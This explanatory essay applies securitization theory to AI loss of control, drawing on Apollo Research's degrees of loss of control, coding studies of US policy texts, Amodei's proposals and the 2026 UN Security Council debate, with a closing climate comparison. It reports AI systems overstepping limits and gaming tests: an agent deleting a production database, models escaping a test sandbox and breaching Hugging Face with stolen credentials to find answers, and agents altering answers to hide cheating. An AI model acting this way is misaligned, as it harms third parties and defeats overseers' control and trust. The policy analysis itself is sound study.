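# Treating loss of control over AI as a national security threat, and what that does to policy

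## What does it mean to treat a danger as a matter of security?

Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act outside human control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Some people who worry about this argue that governments should treat it as a national security threat, because such threats get money, senior attention and quick decisions. Critics worry that the label also brings in defense ministries and intelligence agencies, which were built to deal with enemies, borders and secrets. A government that gives them the problem may end up with export controls, which limit the foreign countries or persons that may receive a technology, when it needed safety standards, which set rules for how anyone must build, test, document or monitor an AI system. It may also find it harder to work with rival states whose own AI systems could escape control.

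In international relations scholarship, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Scholars developed the idea with armies, dissidents, migrants and pollution in mind, and it needs some adjustment to fit AI.

### What counts as loss of control

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI testing organization Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), compares two competing definitions of loss of control that came out of long consultations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the term for the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The difference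 matters for a recent case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers that case, but the Safety Report's does not, because people regained control easily.

To get past the definitions, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 specific enough for a cost estimate. They sorted outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it begins), and arrived at three degrees of loss of control.

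Deviation is the mildest of the three. An AI system departs from what its users intended and does some damage, but somebody stops it at little cost. The deleted database is an example. Bounded loss of control starts at about $1.4 billion of damage. In a 2011 risk assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it did at least $1 billion of damage, and the $1.4 billion figure adjusts that threshold for inflation. People can still contain a bounded event, though perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and the standard case is human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict, and none was small enough to be a deviation. This is a large part of why Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, though they accept that small failures may give early warning of bigger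 ones.

The boundaries are less precise than the dollar figures suggest. Stix and colleagues used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot distinguish a brief catastrophe from a milder one that nobody can stop. The vocabulary is still useful, because Apollo Research warns in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the report, that lumping the degrees together risks overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises.

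Loss of control differs from misuse and from rivalry between states. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help in making a pathogen. In rivalry, the fear is that another country will build or steal a better system and use it to get its way. In both cases, the danger comes from people using the system for their own ends. Loss of control may instead come from misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend, or from what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, which involves no such aims.

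The phrase "loss of control" is easy to misunderstand. In US defense documents it can mean that an adversary has gained control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon. A defense official who hears that a laboratory might lose control of its AI could therefore reasonably think the danger is that someone will steal it.

### From claim to emergency measure

The theory of securitization comes from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School, and its standard statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They studied how a community comes to agree that something threatens its survival, whereas the realist scholars who dominated the field treated threats as facts about the world, mostly military ones. Such agreement is a separate matter from whether the danger is real, since people can accept a false alarm or ignore a real threat.

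The process starts when a securitizing actor, usually someone in authority, presents a development as a threat to the survival of something, called the referent object. This is traditionally the state, but it can be anything from individuals to humanity. The actor also demands that the normal rules give way because the danger is so urgent. This attempt is called a securitizing move, and it succeeds if the audience, the people whose agreement the actor needs, accepts it. Extraordinary measures then become available, which bypass normal rules or debate through means such as secrecy, emergency orders or rule by executive decision.

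Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, as *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) recalls. This securitizing move succeeded even though the weapons did not exist. In Britain, Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but could still go to war because Parliament formally consented. The paper concludes that researchers should look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act.

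That advice addresses a weakness in the Copenhagen School's theory. The school first treated security as a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken, like a bet or a promise. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". By 1998 he and his co-authors had given the audience the final say, writing that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The two positions are in tension, and critics have complained ever since that the school never explained how to recognize acceptance. Under the 1998 definition, the claim need only gain enough resonance to make emergency measures legitimate. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policy changes by degrees. Others divide the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific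 settings, each with its own expectations. This division is useful for AI, because an argument that persuades machine-learning researchers may not persuade the committee that writes the budget.

Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that scholars have also mostly studied successful attempts to frame an issue as a matter of security. This probably makes the word "security" look more powerful than it is.

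### Security without speeches

Some of the most important security policy involves no dramatic speech. The political scientist Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whom he calls the professionals of insecurity. Through their daily work, they joined migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single "security continuum", and other ways of seeing those issues, such as in terms of social inequality, disappeared. Thierry Balzacq similarly found that as officials linked the European Union's databases for sharing information on internal and external security, some of the people who used them came to think of themselves as security professionals. Basaran showed that states use ordinary laws to create the waiting zones inside airports, which look like an exception to normal law.

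So an issue can be securitized without a state of emergency. An office that licenses exports or classifies documents can add AI to its routine work without anyone declaring that the nation's survival is at stake. This broader view is less precise, because if routine administration can count as securitization, researchers need some other way to tell a security measure from a regulation that only mentions security.

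### Threat and risk

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that writers who called risk the new security had confused two ways of speaking about danger. These writers held that governments now used risk to make exceptional measures permanent and to aim them at hypothetical dangers. According to Corry, someone who speaks of a threat points to a direct cause of harm and wants to defend against it, while someone who speaks of a risk points to the conditions that make harm possible and wants to govern those conditions, usually by long-term precaution. He called the second kind of speech riskification. A plainer name is risk-based framing, which presents a danger as a possible harm that people manage by precaution and regulation rather than an enemy they must defeat.

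*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues that includes both alongside ordinary politics.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that people can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defense against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
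| What the speaker can justify | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

They speak of "risk-based securitization", a label Corry would reject because he considers risk politics distinct from securitization. The disagreement is partly about words, since both accounts separate a politics of enemies from a politics of precaution.

Real documents emphasize one approach more than the other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI by theme. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the codings and "militarization" under 2 percent. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, regulation made up about 3 percent and militarization nearly 11, and the text mentions China 696 times. They suggest that an institution's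 mandate shapes its language, which fits Bigo's account. However, their sample is small and they chose it themselves, and counting themes cannot establish how the language affected policy.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

Loss of control differs in scale from a border dispute, because one country's laboratory could set off a strict loss of control that kills people everywhere. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for securitization whose referent object (the thing to be protected) is larger than a state, such as humanity as a whole.

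Claims made on behalf of humanity start at a disadvantage. The Copenhagen School had long argued that most securitization happens at the middle level of world politics, among states and similar groups, because these groups easily cast one another as threats and because a speaker who appeals on behalf of everyone has trouble finding an audience. There is no world parliament to serve as that audience, as the House of Commons did for Blair. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such claims therefore depend on consensus among the major powers, and Nathan Sears blames most past failures on those powers putting their own security first.

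Speakers who appeal to humanity may use the language of either threat or risk. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as using the language of threat. They read the declarations from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, as risk-based. Those declarations also mention existential danger to humanity, but they call for research and prudent international governance.

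### Wæver's case for less security

In the 1980s many reformers wanted to widen the idea of security to include the environment, welfare and migration. Wæver thought they had conceded too much by accepting that security is good and that more of it is better. His slogan was "less security, more politics!", and he proposed desecuritization instead, which means moving an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics.

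Wæver's main evidence was the Cold War in Europe. Communist governments in the East tied public order to the survival of the system, so any push for change gave them a pretext for a crackdown. West German politicians such as Willy Brandt responded with détente, which made those governments feel safer. This left the regimes with fewer threats to use as excuses and opened some room for contact and argument. Wæver thinks détente played an important part in the softening that came before the regimes fell in 1989, but he does not credit it with bringing them down.

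Wæver's discussion of the environment comes closer to AI. As Buzan had said, the security label is attractive because it can mobilize people and resources, but Wæver collected several reasons for caution. Security politics is a contest of wills, while polluters are not trying to defeat their neighbors. The label suggests that the state, especially its centralized agencies, should supply the defense, which suits few environmental problems. It also encourages people to look for a danger outside their borders and overlook their own contribution to it. He and Buzan preferred to treat pollution as an economic matter and make producers and consumers bear its costs.

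Most of this applies to loss of control, and the last worry applies fairly strongly. A country with leading AI laboratories is itself a likely place for a serious failure, and an official trained to look abroad may not look for one at home. The point about wills applies only in part, because a misaligned system that resists shutdown is much more like an opponent than a polluted river is, although a pure malfunction is closer to the river.

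Security measures can also provoke countermeasures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the Copenhagen School, gives the security dilemma as the classic example. When one state acts to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether its purpose is defensive, so they take precautions that leave everyone less secure.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells agree with much of Wæver's argument and prefer risk management for the long run, but they think national security can be useful as a first step. A government can set its own agencies to work more easily than it can start a multilateral negotiation, and some national measures protect other countries too. If one state, fearing an attack on itself, makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, it lowers the danger of an engineered pandemic for everybody. On this view, the benefits of securitization sometimes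 outweigh its harms, and the political theorist Rita Floyd has worked out criteria for when it is justified. The biology example does not answer Wæver's objection to the assumption that more security is always better.

### One incident, described three ways

A convenient test case is a scenario by the researchers Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, which Stix and colleagues class as bounded loss of control. An AI system locks human administrators out of the networks behind critical services. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. Engineers take systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Suppose also that the system came from an American laboratory, and that investigators find a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a server in a rival country. Nobody can yet tell whether spies took the copy or the system sent it there.

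A national security official may describe this as theft by a rival state. That makes a foreign government the threat and the United States the referent object. The natural measures are to secure model weights more tightly, hunt for spies, and use export controls to keep the rival from getting the chips or the next model. Investigators would probably work in secret. Some of these measures would also help against loss of control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that rules to protect weights from China can also keep dangerous models from spreading more widely. But the hospitals went down because an AI system had the power to lock out its administrators, and export controls would not prevent the same model from running in the same American networks the following week with the same powers.

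A regulator would more likely call the incident a hazard. This description involves no enemy, so the regulator would ask about conditions, such as why the system had authority over administrators' access and whether anyone had tested it in a similar setting. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting a system's permissions to what its task requires, testing it before deployment, monitoring it, and keeping an emergency plan ready. These are safety standards, and they apply to an American company as much as to a foreign one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that reporting duties like the one in Biden's 2023 order, which covered training runs and test results, are ordinary practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals and can be justified without talk of survival. The weakness of this description is that a domestic regulator cannot inspect the copy on the foreign server.

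Someone else will say that the incident was a warning to humanity, because the next system might be more capable and nobody might regain control of it, whichever country built it. On this view, the rival government is a fellow victim and a necessary partner. Washington would call that government, share what engineers had learned about removing the system, and propose common limits and a way to check them. A more ambitious plan would have an intergovernmental agency register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think would probably require securitization first. Measures taken in humanity's name can also be harsh. The most extreme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention is mass surveillance to stop anyone from building destructive technology.

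All three descriptions rest on the same facts, but each makes a different fact seem central, and that changes who takes charge. The three can coexist, and a sensible government might want some of each. They conflict when they compete for the same staff and political attention, or when a measure that suits one description undermines another. For example, an official who has just accused the rival of theft will have trouble asking it to share technical data.

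### Which measure, and why

Securitization theory mainly explains how emergency measures become acceptable. It explains much less about which measure a government then picks, so it does not support the claim that describing a danger as a security threat determines the policy. In the United States, people have invoked national security to argue both for safeguards on biological capabilities and for a crash program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence sooner. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how speakers frame the threat and which measures governments adopt.

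Describing a danger as a security threat does not always lead to emergency measures. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) found that apocalyptic language about the climate rarely led to extraordinary action. Governments mostly responded with piecemeal, technical steps typical of risk management.

Wæver wrote that the security label tends to lead to "threat, defense, and often state-centered solutions". He based this claim on the history of the word and the institutions around it. Applied to AI, the claim implies that governments will favor export controls over safety standards, and both over treaties. This is a hypothesis, and a government could choose differently for ordinary reasons, such as which powers the law already gives it or which industries lobby hardest. The research on routine practice comes closest to explaining how the label could have this effect.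 Jef Huysmans, a scholar in that tradition, observes that technical tools and knowledge often exist before the political framing and shape it. If he is right, an agency that already runs an export licensing system may come to see a runaway AI as an export problem.

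## Has loss of control been accepted as a national security threat?

By December 2026 the heads of leading AI companies had told governments that humanity could lose control of AI, and some ministers had publicly agreed. Under the Copenhagen School's theory, a threat has been accepted as a security matter only if that agreement makes exceptional measures legitimate. By this test, the US government has accepted Chinese competition and dangerous model capabilities as security matters far more fully than misalignment. British, French and Chinese statements go further on loss of control, but the measures proposed in them are mostly ordinary regulation.

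### How Americans wrote about AI up to 2024

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took their 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organizations, individual experts and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They drew up a list of codes, or thematic labels, from securitization theory and revised it to 30 codes after a first round of reading. They applied "security" most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). They applied "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

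These totals give long documents more weight than short ones. A commission's report can contribute hundreds of codings, while the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction is a single sentence. Counts of how often two codes occurred together are more informative.

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
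| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

"Control" occurred with "risk" more than seven times as often as with "threat", while the two counts for "security" were much closer. "Catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization", so the discussions of catastrophe and military rivalry seem to have been separate. However, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not break down the "control" code, which may also include arms control and export control.

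Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two patterns in the government texts. In the threat-based pattern, "security", "risk" and "threat" cluster with "adversary" and "militarization". A 2020 report on AI from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, is an extreme case: militarization made up almost 44 percent of its codings. In the risk-based pattern, "risk" clusters with "regulation" and "monitoring". "Risk" made up 42 percent of the codings in Biden's 2023 order. Most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they consider this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI does not fit.

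Only two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue, one of them a 2024 State Department statement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the texts by searching government websites for documents that linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats. This search excluded most documents that made no such link, so the count can't show how rare ordinary treatment was.

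The scientists mostly described humanity as what was in danger. The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety refer to "humanity" and to "states" in the plural, and their repeated use of "catastrophic" conveys an urgency that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not find in the domestic government documents. Exceptions include Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which casts the United States as the defender of the free world against China. But in general, the people who spoke for humanity had expertise but no authority to act, while the security bodies with direct access to the President and Congress wrote about adversaries. The study examines what speakers said but does not measure whether any audience accepted it.

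### The word "safety" in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked what governments do with a danger after taking it up. They collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction, they built a network linking words that tend to occur within 15 words of each other.

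Guo and Zhang measured the strength of each tie between two words with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If p(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain word x, and p(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, the score is ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −ln p(x,y). It is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also counted each word's ties, which they take as a sign of what a government sees as the problem. Another measure gives more weight to ties with well-connected words, and they take it as a sign of where a government exercises power.

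| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected word | high risk | risk | *anquan* (safety or security) |
| Where power is exercised | conformity assessment | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling |
| Closest word to "safety" | health (0.52) | robustness (0.38) | stability (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies a product, the United States tunes a system to perform reliably in each sector, and China keeps a service from disturbing social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it would obstruct coordination even if the governments sincerely wanted it.

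The European result looks solid, since "health" appears in 975 windows. The American result does not, since "robustness" appears in only 15. Each window is 15 words long and moves along one word at a time, so every word is counted 15 times, and the finding apparently depends on a single use of "robustness". Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts record an ideal of governance that may not match what officials do, and that their corpus is a snapshot. The American part quickly became dated, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

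They also assume that all three governments have already securitized AI, which their own results make doubtful. Product certification and sector-by-sector risk management are ordinary regulation, and none of the 20 words closest to "safety" in each jurisdiction refers to losing control of a system or to a system's own aims. Up to 2025, then, official texts said a good deal about safe AI but rather little about loss of control.

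### What Anthropic's chief executive asked for

The case for taking loss of control seriously has come largely from the companies that build AI systems. In a June 2026 essay addressed mainly to American policymakers, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had proved that AI could endanger banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought that serious "autonomy risks", his term for AI systems misbehaving on their own, might come soon after.

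He proposes a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. An independent tester would have to examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism. Companies would also have to report safety incidents promptly and guard their model weights.

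This is a safety standard, and Amodei defends it in terms of risk. He compares present models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He foresees a time when the most powerful systems look more like nuclear material, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and thinks governments may then need harsher measures, but he argues against adopting them before the evidence supports them. This is hardly a securitizing move by the Copenhagen School's definition, since he asks Congress to pass a law and wants to limit the powers that law would create.

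Amodei uses the language of threat later in the essay, in a section on geopolitics. He argues that a country with powerful AI could overwhelm one without it, and that democracies should share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He wants to expand and tighten American export controls on China. He justifies these controls by citing military power and repression, not what the models might do, which is his reason for testing them. So the most prominent company leader to press the issue in Washington does not base his case for export controls on the danger of losing control, although a reader could easily think that both belong to one security program.

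### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 governments had a real case to interpret. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research model could find and exploit security flaws. The models broke out of their closed test environment and found an unknown vulnerability that let them onto the open internet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's reconstruction counts about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Stanciuc (2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

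Whether the breach counts as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI had forbidden the models direct internet access and they got it anyway, which fits the European wording about being unable to reliably direct a model. It does not fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. On Apollo Research's scale it was probably a deviation. It was not misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and no foreign government was involved. That makes it an unusually clear test of whether people would see an AI system's own conduct as the problem.

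OpenAI called the event an unprecedented cybersecurity incident. It shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Hugging Face treated the event as an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Several outside safety experts told *Fortune* that the event may have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. At that level, OpenAI has promised to pause development until it has better controls. The company has not confirmed that the event reached that level.

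People outside the US government were the readiest to call the breach loss of control. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They were particularly concerned about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. In China, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may be out of control?"), explicitly described the breach as AI out of control. The commentary, published on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, compares the models to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. It blames an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong Yan was using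 the breach to criticize a rival, but the proposed remedies were mild: put guardrails on models, set clear limits on what agents may decide, keep records of what they do, and avoid stretching the concept of national security.

The best-known American measures from that summer do not show that Washington saw things the same way. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These were strong interventions, made with few rules and little transparency by Nolan's account, which brings them close to what the theory calls extraordinary measures. But she traces them to the models' capabilities, not to the breach. Officials were asking what a model could do and who should have it, while the breach raised the separate question of what a model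 might do without being asked.

### Before the Security Council

On September 23, 2026, France convened the United Nations Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the ambassadors that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and that Amodei said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Both asked governments to set safeguards. Amodei wanted common standards for testing, including tests for loss of control and misuse.

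Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited the summer's incidents as evidence. According to Stanciuc, he told the ambassadors that AI agents had broken out of containment, mounted joint cyberattacks and altered answers to cover up their cheating. He said a person who did the same would have committed crimes. He proposed that governments license the most advanced AI. He also rejected the companies' complaint that competition traps them in a race, saying they had chosen to race and could stop. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt. This suspicion is a handicap for the argument because its best-known advocates sell AI.

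Officials in the audience disagreed about how to respond. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, mostly warned against cliques and "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models.

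Kratsios denied that the danger justified the measures, which is enough for a securitizing move to fail even when no one denies that the danger exists. The sympathetic governments also accepted few exceptional measures. Miliband took up the claim about disaster and responded with standards, as a government would to a serious but ordinary risk.

It is also unclear how many listeners had the same danger in mind. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes the main question for most world leaders that week as whether humans or machines should make life-and-death decisions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had warned of "killer robots" the day before, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spoke of AI deciding what happens on the battlefield. An army that hands a targeting decision to a machine gives up some control by choice, which differs from the OpenAI case,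 where agents took something nobody had given them. A government can therefore insist on human control of weapons without accepting any claim about misaligned models.

### Trump and "super intelligence"

AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and fears of permanent loss of control center on such systems. In September 2026 President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence in general. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) connects the change to an executive order that month. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that both governments would use the new name, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

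Trump has publicly dismissed warnings about losing control of AI. On September 21, two days before the Security Council met, he said that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he used that word when Amodei called for a slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails to keep AI from going rogue. That month he also told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

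That last remark is itself a national security argument, one that treats American leadership as what is at stake and China as the threat. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that an administration that reasons this way can call any slowing of American AI strategically dangerous. The security framing then works against people who want protection from loss of control, because it treats the slowdown they ask for as a danger.

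Trump's position has since softened, at least in tone. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects remarks from November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump said that they would do "some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The post's title also quotes Trump as saying of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Trump moved from "hoax" to "guardrails" in a couple of months and may move back, and the only specific commitment concerns weapons. Still, the remarks are some evidence that Trump, the most important person in Washington to persuade, has not made up his mind.

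### The *Qiushi* essay

The plainest official-sounding statement that misalignment threatens humanity came from Beijing. On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, systems might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan lists this risk after more familiar dangers, including deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, but attributes it to the systems' own goals. Qing Yuan adds that no country can handle such risks alone.

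Later in the essay, Qing Yuan attacks "certain countries", evidently the United States above all, for turning AI into a security matter across the board, imposing round after round of export controls and damaging the trust that cooperation needs. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026) ("Working together for fair and reasonable global AI governance"), a follow-up by the journal's website, Qiushi Online, proposes laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. It also opposes putting one country's security above another's. It recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

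Qing Yuan makes a claim about human survival and pairs it with risk-management measures, but rejects the national security frame outright. The rejection is self-interested, since China is the main target of American export controls, and China's own officials also bring security into technology policy. Guo and Zhang found that Chinese texts use a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and tie it to social stability.

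It is unclear how far the essay speaks for the Chinese government. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls its language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. In the same post, jacquesthibs writes that the essay may reflect only the journal's view and does not call for slowing down. Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering". Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued at the time in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart.

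### Which danger gets the measures

Governments' actions are better evidence of acceptance than their words. Fear of China and of what new models can do has led Washington to restrict exports and to hold back finished products from American companies. Fear of misalignment has so far produced a Security Council briefing, a British promise about the G20, and talk of guardrails between Washington and Beijing, none of which required anyone to set aside normal rules.

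One reason may be that existing procedures can handle the cases. The OpenAI agents escaped their developers' control by committing what looked like a computer crime. Companies and police already know how to contain and report such a crime and patch the hole, and they can do all this without deciding whether the intruder had aims of its own. A misaligned system that did its damage in a less familiar way might be harder to fit into an existing category.

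The advocates' choice of words probably matters too. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he used the phrase "significant national security risk" to mean that Chinese companies might pull ahead. He and Altman talked about humanity when they discussed loss of control. An official who hears both messages could reasonably conclude that China is the security problem and that runaway AI is a matter for scientists and the United Nations.

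The lack of emergency measures does not prove that nobody believed the people who fear loss of control, because most of them have been asking for testing, licensing and common standards. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei wants, with loss of control as one of four grounds for blocking a model, the US government would have accepted the danger as fully as he asks without securitizing it. A stronger criticism of Washington is that Kratsios, speaking for the US at the Council, also turned down new global rules.

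## What did security framing do for climate policy?

By the time the Security Council took up the risks of advanced AI in September 2026, it had been arguing about climate change for nineteen years. People who wanted faster action on climate had similarly hoped that governments would do more about a slow, technical danger if they saw it as a threat to security. The security argument did fairly well at getting governments' attention and, in the United States, at getting the armed forces to prepare themselves and their bases for a warmer world, but its link to emissions cuts is weak.

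### From a British debate to a Russian veto

The UN Security Council held its first debate on climate change on April 17, 2007, at Britain's request. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007), the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said the issue was not narrow national security but "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world". The states in the debate split. China's representative said the Council lacked the expertise to handle climate change and the broad participation needed for widely acceptable proposals. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the General Assembly and other UN bodies. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, answered that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened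 large nations.

A 2009 UN report described climate change as a "threat multiplier". In 2011 the Security Council agreed on a presidential statement on the subject after a debate that Germany had called, according to the website Climate Diplomacy. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger tried to pass a full resolution asking the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risk a central part of the UN's conflict prevention strategies. The draft set no limits on emissions, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI judged that its main purpose was symbolic.

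On December 13, twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed even though 113 countries had co-sponsored it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* summarizes the objectors' reasons. Russia said the text would divert attention from the real causes of conflict in particular countries and give UN staff a range of new mandates. India said it would hand climate policy to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries, while rich countries were providing less money than they had promised. China wanted to "avoid securitization of climate issues" and feared the resolution would give developed countries new excuses to shirk their responsibilities.

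The three objected to the forum and to the countries promoting it, but none denied that climate change was dangerous. Some supporters shared part of their suspicion. Kenya voted for the draft but pointed out that some of its strongest backers had supported rich countries in backing away from commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier. France also voted in favor but, according to the conflict research organization Crisis Group, did not co-sponsor the draft because it worried that a veto would set back the whole discussion.

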